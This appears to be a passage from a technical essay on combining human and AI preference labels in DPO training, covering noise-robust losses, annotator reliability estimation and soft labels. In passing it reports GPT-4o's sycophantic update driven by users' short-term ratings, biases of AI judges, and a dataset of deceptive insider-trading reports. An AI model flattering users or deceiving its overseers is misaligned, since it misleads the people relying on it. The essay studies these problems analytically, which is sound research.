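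In fact-checking, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that a model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for single raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of raters. But in the 280 cases where the model was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Xu and colleagues found a much larger gap in the model's favour across a wider range of tasks, including expert science questions and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of items and a majority of lay people on 49.9%.

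In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used Xu and colleagues' findings to prompt GPT-5.4-mini to decide from each question alone whether a person or an AI should answer it. They told the model that AI outperforms lay raters on most items, but that people clearly do better on a "small but critical set". The set includes facts that anyone can look up about named people and places, conversations in which someone is manipulating someone else, everyday fraud, slow mechanical work such as counting characters, and judgements that depend on shared culture, such as what people find funny.

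Their own data, from July and August 2026, don't fit this description very well. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 AI safety items, and took the most common answer among three people as the human answer. People were right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. The last column of the table shows how often the AI was right when only one of the two was. Some entries were calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

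| Study and model | AI right | People right | Only AI right | Only people right | AI's share of these conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | 68.9% | 49.9% | 27.9% | 8.9% | 76% |
| Shi and colleagues, Sonnet | 65.3% | 62.5% | 15.5% | 12.7% | 55% |
| Shi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% | 62.5% | 14.2% | 13.2% | 52% |

A developer who always sided with the AI would do well on the first set of items and barely better than chance on the others. Neither set is typical of preference data, because Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which a test model scored below 70%, which leaves out the easy material where models are nearly perfect. The models in the table also aren't their makers' largest, so a stronger judge might be right in more of the conflicts. But a developer can't assume that an AI that is more accurate than lay raters on one task will be more accurate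 on another. The routing rules didn't carry over either. Using them to choose the source gave accuracy about one point lower, on average, than using the AI throughout, a difference small enough to be chance.

The conflicts with Sonnet fall into recognisable groups.

| Kind of item | Only people right | Only Sonnet right |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two nearly identical replies a user preferred | 42 | 25 |
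| Which of two clearly different replies a user preferred | 28 | 75 |
| Honest reports about insider trading, to be cleared of deception | 31 | 2 |
| Deceptive reports about insider trading, to be caught | 0 | 4 |
| Unsafe household tasks that a robot should refuse | 48 | 2 |
| Safe household tasks that it should carry out | 1 | 15 |
| Cultural questions where Sonnet marked several answers as true | 96 | 23 |
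| Cultural questions where Sonnet marked one answer as true | 20 | 133 |

Sonnet was too cautious about honest reports and not cautious enough about dangerous chores, so the difference isn't that people are more cautious. Both sources make systematic errors, and always favouring one would keep all of its errors.

Adding a second AI judge helps less than adding people. Human committees corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for the human–model pairs, so agreement between two AI judges is weaker confirmation than it appears.

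A person and an AI can't simply work together on a label, because people who see the AI's view tend to adopt it, which makes their labels partly AI labels. When Shi and colleagues showed raters Sonnet's three leading answers with reasons, the raters' accuracy on the cases Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. They didn't assign raters to conditions at random, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. But Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which people's accuracy clearly improved only where the AI was already correct.

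### Accuracy and authority

The argument so far applies to questions with a correct answer. The usual objection to trusting AI labels is that on questions of taste or morals, the label reflects the preferences of someone other than the user. The judge model's developer trained its own tastes into the model, and whoever wrote the model's instructions decided what it should reward. A handful of Anthropic researchers chose the 16 principles in *Constitutional AI*, by their own account in a fairly ad hoc way. Xu and colleagues, who do not oppose AI oversight, also say that judgements about human intentions need human grounding.

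A sceptic could argue that much of this applies to human labels too. The company that buys them also writes the annotators' instructions, and the annotators are partly guessing what other people would like. Shi and colleagues' data include a small test of how well outsiders guess, using 412 held-out pairs in which the correct answer was the reply the original user had preferred. Three strangers voting together matched the user 46.1% of the time and Sonnet did so 53.4% of the time, neither of which is clearly different from chance.

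For one of these pairs, the researchers had not shown the outsiders the earlier conversation, in which the user had presumably mentioned a film. The user had asked whether music can have bad effects on hormones. Both replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether they resembled what the user had seen in the film, and the user preferred that one. Sonnet and Gemini both chose the other reply. Sonnet's explanation called the question about the film out of place, and Gemini's marked it as irrelevant or invented, with 100% confidence. Three people working alone sided with the user, while all six who saw an AI's analysis sided with the AI.

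The objection is right that factual accuracy gives a labeller no authority over what people want, but this supports the user's own label far more than a paid annotator's. Users' own labels are also unreliable, because people are entitled to say what they like but can still reward something in the moment that they wouldn't choose on reflection. OpenAI added users' ratings to GPT-4o's training, and in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

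### Can written principles answer the objection?

Defenders of AI labels reply that their standard is at least written down. Anyone can read 16 principles, object to one and propose a better one, whereas 100,000 annotators' clicks don't record the reasons behind them. The developer can then relabel the dataset in about a day, which would take people months.

People outside the AI company can also write the principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 Americans propose principles and vote on them, then trained a model on the outcome. Roughly half of the content overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version and was about as capable. This partly answers the complaint about who writes the rules, although a vote among Americans doesn't settle the question for people elsewhere.

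The reply is weaker on whether the labels follow the rules. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o even though its Model Spec, a published document setting out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, so nothing in it checked whether the model followed that rule. OpenAI had also said that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to apply the Model Spec, so users' approval influenced how the models applied a rule that was meant to limit the effect of that approval.

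Shi and colleagues' routing experiment is a narrower test of how a model applies written rules. They ran GPT-5.4-mini twice with the same rules, adding eight worked examples the second time. It changed its choice between a person and an AI on 20 of 54 logic puzzles about who is telling the truth. Its stated reasons changed too, describing the same puzzles as mechanical execution when it chose a person and as formal reasoning when it chose an AI. The task was to sort questions rather than judge answers, and people given those rules might have wavered as much. But the result shows that a reader can inspect every word of a standard and still be unable to predict the labels. The principles also don't cover everything that a judge passes on. No published principle favours pesto over ketchup, and nobody's instructions include the biases of LLM judges towards position or familiar prose.

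Revising a principle therefore only helps if someone first notices that the labels are wrong. At OpenAI, the people best placed to notice were the expert testers, whom the company describes as model designers who had internalised the Model Spec. They had the written standard, as an AI judge does, and enough time with the model to form a view, which a user giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down does not have. Most comparisons of human and AI labels leave out labels from experts like these and compare a carefully instructed model with a hurried person.

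## Treating both sources as noisy readings of one preference

Hurried people and carefully instructed models both make mistakes, so a developer may not want to treat either as the standard. The developer can instead assume that each pair has one true preference, which nobody observes directly, and that every label is an imperfect reading of it. The developer then estimates how often each source is wrong and weights its labels accordingly.

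### Who is probably right in a conflict

Suppose a person picks the worse answer on 10% of pairs and an AI judge does so on 30%, that their errors are independent, and that each answer is equally likely to be the better one. They conflict when exactly one is wrong. Only the judge is wrong on 27% of pairs (0.9 × 0.3), and only the person is wrong on 7% (0.1 × 0.7), so when they conflict the person is right with probability 27/34, or 0.79.

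Now suppose three judges of this kind all disagree with the person. If the judges err independently, the chance that the person is right and all three are wrong is 0.9 × 0.3³, or 0.0243. The chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.7³, or 0.0343. The probability that the person is right falls to 0.41, so the developer should follow the judges, even though each of them errs three times as often as the person.

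If the three judges always make the same mistakes, they count as one judge and the probability goes back to 0.79. Real judges fall between this case and full independence. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two models. Three judges would have that correlation if they gave one shared verdict on 60% of pairs and voted independently on the rest. The person would then be right with probability 0.76, so the second and third judges would add very little.

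For independent sources, these calculations amount to a weighted vote. A source with error rate $e$ gets a weight of $\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$, which is zero for a source that is wrong half the time. The weight is 2.20 for the person and 0.85 for each judge, so it takes three judges to outvote the person.

### Label smoothing and robust DPO

The simplest way to allow for errors in DPO is to assume one flip rate $e$ for the whole dataset. Write $\ell(z)$ for the DPO loss on a pair with its observed label and $\ell(\bar z)$ for the loss with that label reversed. Label smoothing mixes the two:

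$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}=(1-e)\,\ell(z)+e\,\ell(\bar z)$$

Chowdhury and colleagues credit this version of DPO to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, who called it conservative DPO. At a flip rate of 0.2, the loss gives the observed label a weight of 0.8 and the reversed label a weight of 0.2. The loss on a pair is then smallest when the model gives the marked answer an 80% chance of winning, which corresponds to a margin of 1.39. This stops training from pushing that probability ever closer to 100% on the basis of a single label.

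But smoothing doesn't undo the damage done by random errors. In the earlier example, flipping 20% of the labels at random cut an answer's share from 90% to 74% and its best margin from 2.20 to 1.05. Smoothing then lowers the effective share to 64% and the best margin to 0.59.

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts the reversed label instead of adding it:

$$\ell_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(z)-e\,\ell(\bar z)}{1-2e}$$

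At a flip rate of 0.2, this gives the observed label's loss a weight of 1.33 and the reversed label's loss a weight of −0.33. The observed label is correct 80% of the time. When it is wrong, the correct and wrong labels swap weights. The correct label's loss therefore has an average weight of 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and the wrong label's loss has an average weight of 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0. This makes the average loss the same as with clean labels, and the best margin in the example returns to 2.20.

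Robust DPO's loss is noisier than ordinary DPO's. Because it gives the observed label a weight above 1, the loss on a single pair has no minimum, as in DDPO. It also moves the model more strongly toward every label, including the wrong ones, and relies on the correct labels outnumbering them.

Robust DPO and label smoothing both assume that labels are flipped at random at a known rate. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that flipped labels leave robust DPO's optimum unchanged only if the developer sets the rate to exactly its true value. They leave label smoothing's optimum unchanged only at a rate of 0.5, where both labels count equally and the model learns nothing from either.

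Chowdhury and colleagues choose the rate by testing several values on held-out labels. On Anthropic's dialogue data, 0.1 worked best of the four they tried. But held-out labels contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels. This does little harm if the errors are random. If the labels are biased towards longer responses, however, the tuning will favour a model with the same bias.

They tested the correction on data that fit its assumptions by training GPT-2 large to continue film reviews positively, using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped at random. A sentiment classifier then scored the reviews from 0 to 1. After 1,000 training steps, the average score was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for label smoothing and 0.99 for robust DPO, the same as for DPO on clean labels. Robust DPO had a smaller advantage on the dialogue data, which had no artificial flips. With Llama-2-7B, it raised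 the starting model's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for label smoothing.

### A separate flip rate for each pair

A tired annotator is more likely to make a mistake on two long answers than on two short ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore let the flip rate vary from pair to pair. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, minimises

$$\ell_{\text{FA}}=-\log\big[(1-e_x)\,\sigma(m)+e_x\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

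where $e_x$ is the flip rate for this pair and $m$ is the margin in favour of the marked answer. The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing the observed label. Either the true preference was for the marked answer and the label survived, or it was for the other answer and the label flipped.

Each method changes how strongly a label affects the model. The table shows the label's weight in the gradient at a flip rate of 0.2.

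| Model's implied probability of the label | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | Flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

When the model strongly favours the answer a label rejects, robust DPO makes its largest updates towards the label, while flipping-aware DPO makes only small ones. At a flip rate of 0.5, the label has no effect in flipping-aware DPO, and above 0.5 the method trains the model towards the opposite answer.

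This difference matters when a person and a judge conflict. Suppose the developer sets a flip rate of 0.1 for the person and 0.3 for the judge, and the person marks A while the judge marks B. In robust DPO, the person's label sets a target of 1.125 for A and the judge's sets a target of −0.75. These average 0.19, so on this pair the model learns to prefer B, the choice of the less reliable source. Robust DPO amplifies the judge's labels more because it has to correct for more random error in them. The average over many similar pairs is correct, but it is noisy unless the developer also gives the human labels more weight. The flipping-aware loss on the same two labels is smallest when A has an 81% chance of winning, so it favours A, the person's choice.

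The difficulty is estimating the flip rates. If 74% of the labels on some kind of pair favour the longer answer, the true share could be 90% with 20% of labels flipped, 74% with none flipped, or 10% with 80% flipped. All three fit the labels equally well, and collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't help tell them apart.

Xu, Ye and colleagues estimate each pair's flip rate with a logistic regression on the answers' lengths, their perplexity and the rewards that the model in training assigns to them. They alternate between updating this regression and the language model. They start from a partly trained language model because neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels, so such a model can help to identify the flips. This probably works less well when the errors themselves follow a general pattern, such as a preference for longer answers, because the model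 will learn that pattern early too.

A judge that favours long answers is also hard to catch because the regression's inputs include the size of the difference in length but not which answer is longer. The regression can learn that labels are often wrong when the lengths differ a lot, but not that they are wrong mainly when they favour the longer answer.

Xu, Ye and colleagues prove that their loss has the same optimum as DPO on clean labels if the flip rates are accurate. They also prove that the regression converges to the right flip rates if the language model already gives the true preference probabilities. Neither proof covers training that starts with both the flip rates and the model's probabilities wrong.

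They tested flipping-aware DPO by flipping the labels on every pair that a simulated noise model scored above a threshold. The noise model used the kinds of features the method was designed around, but the regression received only the lengths. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, a Pythia-1B model trained with flipping-aware DPO ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for DPO and 47.7% for robust DPO.

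With no added flips, the figures were 73.1% for flipping-aware DPO and 68.2% for DPO, but the win rates of the two models' answers were nearly identical, at 66.9% and 67.0%. The method can clearly recover from flips that follow a pattern like the one it was built for, but there is much less evidence that it corrects errors already present in real labels.

### Setting suspect pairs aside

A developer can also remove labels that look wrong. Liang and colleagues' method, ROPO, alternates between training the model and dropping the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. The model then writes new answers to the dropped prompts, and ROPO pairs some of these with original answers and adds the pairs to the data, always marking the original answer as better.

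Ordinary DPO loss is a poor guide to which labels are wrong, so ROPO adds a second term:

$$\ell_{\text{ROPO}}=\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\big[-\log\sigma(m)+\alpha\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

Liang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 14 in their main experiments, so the second term dominates. Its value inside the brackets can't exceed $\alpha$ however strongly the model disagrees with a label, which limits the influence of a wrong label. On its own, this term would make the model completely certain of whichever answer the majority of labels favours. Randomly flipping fewer than half the labels wouldn't change the majority or the result, but a 51% preference would become 100%. They keep some of the ordinary DPO loss partly because it better preserves minority preferences.

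In a test with Llama-2-7B on summaries of Reddit posts, about 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO loss had flipped labels, compared with about 34% of those with the highest DPO loss. This is an improvement, but about 40% of the dropped pairs had their original labels.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred Mistral-7B's answers over a comparison answer. The comparison answer came from an older OpenAI model for UltraFeedback and was the dataset's preferred summary for the summaries.

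| Data and method | No added flips | 20% random flips | 40% random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| UltraFeedback, ROPO | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |
| Summaries, DPO | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Summaries, ROPO | 79.0% | 77.8% | 75.8% |

ROPO led by 16 points on summaries with no added flips, and Liang and colleagues concluded from this that the dataset already contains many wrong labels. The extra pairs could also explain some of the lead, because they train the model to favour the dataset's answers over its own. On UltraFeedback with 40% flips, the new loss added 3.7 points to DPO's win rate, filtering added another 1.7, and the extra pairs lowered it by 0.4. This breakdown doesn't support Liang and colleagues' claim that filtering is the most effective part of ROPO.

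Filtering by loss can be risky when human labels are a small minority. In the earlier example, 70% of 1,000 human labels and 30% of 9,000 AI labels favour the short answer. A model trained on the pooled labels leans towards the long answer, so the 3,400 labels for the short one have the highest loss. Dropping 2,000 of them at random would remove about 41% of the human labels but 18% of the AI labels. The share for the short answer would fall from 34% to 17.5%, and the best margin would move from −0.66 to −1.55, further from what people prefer.

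A gentler option is to keep the suspect pairs but ignore their labels. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) do this for image generators in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*. One picture may look more attractive while the other matches the prompt better, and a single label doesn't record that conflict. Their method, Semi-DPO, first trains a model on pairs where one picture is better in both respects. It then uses the trained model to label the conflicting pairs, and repeats the process. They report better alignment with people's preferences without any new human labels.

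A developer with human and AI labels could treat the pairs on which they agree as correctly labelled. If the two sources made independent errors on 10% and 30% of pairs, they would agree on 66% of pairs and be right on about 95% of those, which is better than either source alone. But the agreed pairs may not be representative. If the AI judge always chooses the longer answer, it agrees with people only where they chose the longer answer. The shorter answer would never win in those pairs, so a model trained on them would probably agree with the judge on the rest.

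### Estimating reliability from the labels themselves

The agreement rate between two sources can't show how accurate either one is. With a third source, the problem becomes solvable, provided that all three err independently. Let $p$ be the person's accuracy, $a_1$ and $a_2$ the person's agreement rates with two judges, and $a_{12}$ the judges' agreement rate with each other. Then

$$(2p-1)^2=\frac{(2a_1-1)(2a_2-1)}{2a_{12}-1}$$

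If the person agrees with each judge on 66% of pairs and the judges agree with each other on 58%, the right-hand side is 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64. Assuming the person does better than chance, $p$ is 0.9, and we can calculate this without knowing the correct answer to any pair.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) builds a DPO method on the same principle, using a statistical technique from 1979. The method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimisation (RGPO), gives each annotator an error table with three rows for the true preference (A, B or a tie) and three columns for the label given. One entry might show that when A is truly better, the annotator marks a tie 30% of the time. The table can therefore distinguish someone who often avoids choosing from someone who often chooses wrongly.

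The procedure alternates between two steps. It first uses the current error tables to estimate the true preference on each pair:

$$\gamma_{it}\;\propto\;\pi_t\prod_{j}C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

Here $\gamma_{it}$ is the probability that the true preference on pair $i$ is $t$, $\pi_t$ is how common that preference is overall, and $C^{(j)}_{t,y_{ij}}$ is the entry in annotator $j$'s table for giving label $y_{ij}$ when the truth is $t$. This is the calculation that gave 0.79, extended to allow ties. The second step recomputes each table by counting how often the annotator gave each label, weighted by these probabilities. Repeating the two steps never makes the fit to the labels worse, but it may converge to a solution that isn't the best one.

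Each pair's label is its most probable preference, and pairs labelled as ties are removed from the training set. An annotator's reliability is the average of the table's three entries for correct labels.

RGPO then weights each pair by how strongly reliable annotators agree. It ignores ties, weights the remaining votes by reliability, and calculates a consistency score of one minus the entropy of the vote, a measure of how evenly it splits. The final weight is

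$$\tilde s=\tfrac12\left[\tanh\left(\frac{s}{\lambda}\right)+1\right]$$

where $s$ is the consistency score and $\lambda$ is a setting that is normally 1.

| Vote among equally reliable annotators | Consistency score | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

A 3 to 2 vote scores close to zero for consistency but keeps more than half of the maximum weight. The formula gives no weight below one half for any $\lambda$, and a unanimous pair counts only 1.7 times as much as one that split 3 to 2. According to an appendix, the output is normalised to between 0 and 1. If that means stretching the weights so that the lowest becomes 0, contested pairs would count for much less.

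The weight also leaves the label hard, so on a 3 to 2 pair, DPO still pushes the margin up without limit, only less strongly.

### What RGPO achieved

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two datasets in which several people labelled each pair. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs and 227 annotators, some of them experts in their field. HelpSteer2 has 11,824 pairs but doesn't record who gave which label, so the researchers treated all the first labels as coming from one annotator, all the second labels as coming from another, and so on up to six. This may pick up some regularities in the data, but it can't show which people were reliable.

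They trained two models on each dataset with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SimPO (which uses no reference model). The comparison runs used a simple majority of the votes. The table gives the DPO results on AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for answer length) and Arena-Hard, benchmarks on which a language model compares answers.

| Data and model | Before training | DPO | DPO with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
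| MultiPref, Llama 3 8B | 30.3% / 36.9% | 35.6% / 43.7% | 38.3% / 46.6% |
| MultiPref, Qwen2.5 7B | 49.1% / 74.4% | 50.8% / 78.2% | 52.0% / 77.1% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B | 30.3% / 36.9% | 28.8% / 35.0% | 31.8% / 36.7% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen2.5 7B | 49.1% / 74.4% | 44.3% / 74.8% | 46.4% / 76.9% |

Across all methods and measures, RGPO scored higher in 32 of 36 comparisons, and 15 of these gains were statistically significant. Most of the gains with DPO were modest. On HelpSteer2, ordinary DPO left both models worse on AlpacaEval 2 than before training, so RGPO mainly limited the damage. The largest gains came with SimPO. On the same dataset, ordinary SimPO lowered Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%, while SimPO with RGPO lowered it to 26.1%.

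Most of the benefit seems to come from estimating the true preferences. For Llama on MultiPref, using the estimated labels without the consistency weights achieved most of full RGPO's improvement over DPO, with 37.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and 45.4% on Arena-Hard. Using the weights with majority labels gave 35.8% and 42.5%, which is no better overall than DPO.

The estimated labels differ from majority labels partly because they include many more ties. On MultiPref, the share of ties rose from 12% to 29%, so RGPO trained on about 19% fewer pairs. Training time also fell by about 19%, so the smaller dataset explains what Huang and colleagues present as an efficiency gain. Dropping doubtful pairs may also explain some of the improvement in quality. When the researchers removed only the labels that annotators had marked as unsure or guesses, DPO scored 45.2% on Arena-Hard, an improvement about half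 as large as RGPO's.

The evidence for the weights is weaker still. When the researchers used the raw consistency scores, which nearly remove contested pairs, the AlpacaEval 2 result fell to 35.5%, the same as DPO. Changing $\lambda$ moved the result between 36.1% and 39.1% with no clear trend. That range is as large as RGPO's whole gain, and the researchers list only one random seed in their training set-up, so chance could account for much of the gain.

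Huang and colleagues tested only human annotators, but their method would also allow a developer to add an AI judge. The judge could label every pair, so the method would estimate its error table precisely. People who label only a few pairs would be harder to assess. On MultiPref, the annotators with the lowest reliability scores were mostly those with too few labels for a stable estimate.

### When the majority shares a bias

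RGPO assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the true preference. Two AI judges that both favour long answers violate this assumption. The three-source formula shows how serious the effect can be. The rows below differ only in how the judges' errors are related. In every row, the person is right on 90% of pairs and each judge on 70%, and the person agrees with each judge on 66%.

| Judges' errors | Judges agree with each other | Person's estimated accuracy | Each judge's estimated accuracy |
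|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 90% | 70% |
| Correlation of 0.60 | 83% | 70% | 91% |
| Identical | 100% | 66% | 100% |

With a correlation of 0.60, the estimates are almost exactly reversed. The judges agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, and the formula counts the extra agreement as accuracy. The alternating procedure has the same weakness. Annotators who usually side with the majority get high reliability scores, so their votes count for more in the next round, while someone who correctly picks the short answer against the majority looks unreliable.

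People can share a bias in the same way. If most annotators skim and reward padding, the few who read carefully will get low scores.

RGPO's error tables can't detect a preference for longer answers, because they record only whether someone favours answer A or answer B. They could reveal a judge that usually chooses whichever answer comes first. A developer who suspected a length bias could sort each pair so that A is always the longer answer, and the tables would then record mistakes in each direction separately. The developer would still need to know which bias to look for and have a source that doesn't share it. It would also help to count several judges from one model family as a single annotator, and to set the true preference in advance for some pairs that experts have checked.

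The method can treat a difference in taste as an error. In one MultiPref example, someone asks for good ways to keep food warm, and both answers are lists of reasonable tips. Two annotators preferred each list, and RGPO labelled one the winner. Huang and colleagues say that the estimated preference summarises the labels and isn't meant to force a single objectively correct answer. But the procedure still treats the two votes for the other list mostly as mistakes, so an annotator whose tastes regularly differ from the majority's gets a lower reliability score, and their labels get less weight on every other pair.

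## Keeping the disagreement instead of resolving it

On another view, many conflicts arise because people want different things or read the prompt differently. Giving such a pair a single label discards that information, so the developer should keep the disagreement in the data and train on it.

AI labels can hide disagreement between people. If 60 of 100 people choose a short answer about sleep and 40 choose a long one, the human labels show that a large minority exists. An AI judge that imitates a typical reader may choose the short answer all 100 times. Its labels would match the majority's choice but leave no record of the 40 people who chose the long answer.

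### What divides people

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the individual human labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators chose different answers on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read small samples of these pairs and classified the causes of disagreement. A pair could have several causes, and the table omits the rarest.

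| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described what such a server does, while the other showed a command prompt and waited for input, and both are reasonable readings of the request.

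Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. They are probably right, but they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators. For example, annotators could disagree about a long answer because some like detail, or because some stopped reading halfway.

They also tested whether an LLM judge picks a winner less often when people are divided. On MultiPref, it picked one on 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed and 73.8% of those where they were divided. The judge also favoured one side on matters that divide people. When one answer complied with a request and the other refused, it chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

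### Training on the split

A soft label records a split as a probability, such as 0.6 for the short answer. The simplest way to use it in DPO is to replace the fixed flip rate in label smoothing, also called conservative DPO, with each pair's own probability. The loss is then smallest when the model gives the short answer a 60% chance of winning, which is a margin of 0.41. Ordinary DPO has the same optimum if the developer keeps all 100 votes as separate labels, so soft labels change the target only when they replace a majority vote or a single label.

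*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* uses the probability differently. In the DPO formula, it replaces the probability of each answer with a weighted geometric average of both answers' probabilities. If $p$ is the soft label for the favoured answer and $m$ is the margin towards it, the loss simplifies to

$$\ell_{\text{geo}}=-\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,m\big)$$

A unanimous pair has $p=1$, which gives ordinary DPO. At $p=0.6$, the margin is multiplied by 0.2, and at $p=0.5$ it is multiplied by zero, so an evenly split pair has no effect on the model. The table shows how strongly a 60–40 pair pushes the model towards the majority's answer at different margins. Negative numbers mean a push back towards the minority's answer.

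| Margin towards the majority's answer | DPO on the majority label | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.28 | 0.08 |

Both soft-label methods start with the same small gradient. Conservative DPO raises the margin until it matches the split, and reduces it if it goes higher. Geometric DPO makes the model learn slowly from a divided pair, but its loss has no minimum at any finite margin. With enough training, the model would still favour the majority's choice completely instead of learning the split.

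In the 2024 experiments, researchers trained PaLM 2-XS on soft labels from PaLM 2-L, which also graded the results. Nearly all the labels in popular datasets were above 0.95, so the researchers built new sets of pairs with less one-sided preferences. The table shows how often each model's answer beat one from GPT-4.

| Data | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday plans | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |
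| Everyday plans, confident labels removed | 67.6% | 44.6% | 72.4% |
| Helpful dialogue | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| Harmless dialogue | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% |

Geometric DPO won throughout. Conservative DPO did badly on the plans, although on average it predicted the judge's labels best of the three. The researchers explain that matching the labels' probabilities is a different goal from writing the best single answer.

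We can learn little from these results about divided opinion among people. The labels came from PaLM 2-L's probability of naming each answer, so a label of 0.6 meant that one model was unsure, not that 40% of people would disagree. The same model also graded the results, so the test couldn't show whether a minority was better served. The paper leaves training on real human votes to future work.

Later methods changed how models train on pairs whose answers are rated nearly equal. In *DPL*, Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) note that GPT-4 rated the two answers about equally in roughly 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. If both answers are good, their method drops the comparison and trains the model to imitate one of them. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) extended the Bradley-Terry model to include ties. *ADPO* (2025) compared soft and hard labels in 12 synthetic scenarios. Hard labels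 did better in seven, mostly those with heavy noise, and soft labels did better in five, so soft labels are not better in general.

A developer also needs a source for the probabilities, and asking four people about each pair costs four times as much as asking one. Zhang and colleagues instead tried to predict disagreement, using reward models that give each answer a range of scores. Given one pair that people disagreed on and one they agreed on, these models would identify the disputed pair 58% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Standard reward models did slightly worse than guessing.

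### One model for a 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of users want short answers and 40% want long ones, and DPO learns this split exactly. At a beta of 0.1, the margin of 0.41 makes the odds of a short answer about 58 times higher than under the reference model. If the reference model wrote both kinds equally often, the trained model would write short answers 98% of the time. A soft label of 0.6 sets the probability that an answer wins a comparison, not how often the model writes it.

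Making the model's output match the split wouldn't satisfy everyone either.

| How often the model writes short answers | Brief-answer users satisfied | Long-answer users satisfied | All users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 60% of the time | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Whenever the user wants one | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that matches the split satisfies fewer people than one that is always brief, because it often gives each group the wrong kind of answer. A medium answer might be an acceptable compromise, or it might annoy everybody. The result in the last row requires information about what this user wants, which has to come from a question to the user, stored history or inference. A soft label doesn't provide that information because it doesn't record who cast the votes.

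### What a developer needs to know about users

The example treats everyone's preference as equally strong. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) let different types of user have different reward functions and ask how to train one model for all of them. They argue that it should maximise the average reward across users. They reject choosing the answer that is best for the worst-off type, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards doesn't change how that type votes or which answer has the highest average, but it can change which answer is best for the worst-off type.

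Ordinary DPO doesn't maximise this average. Suppose that short answers are worth 2 points more than long ones to the 60%, and long answers are worth 4 points more to the 40%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group chooses the short answer 88% of the time and the second group 2% of the time, so short answers get 54% of the votes. DPO learns to favour them, although long answers are better by 0.4 points on average. If everyone preferred short answers by 0.14 points, the votes would also split 54–46, but short answers would be better on average. Anonymous labels would look the same in both cases, and Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the average-reward ranking from such labels alone.

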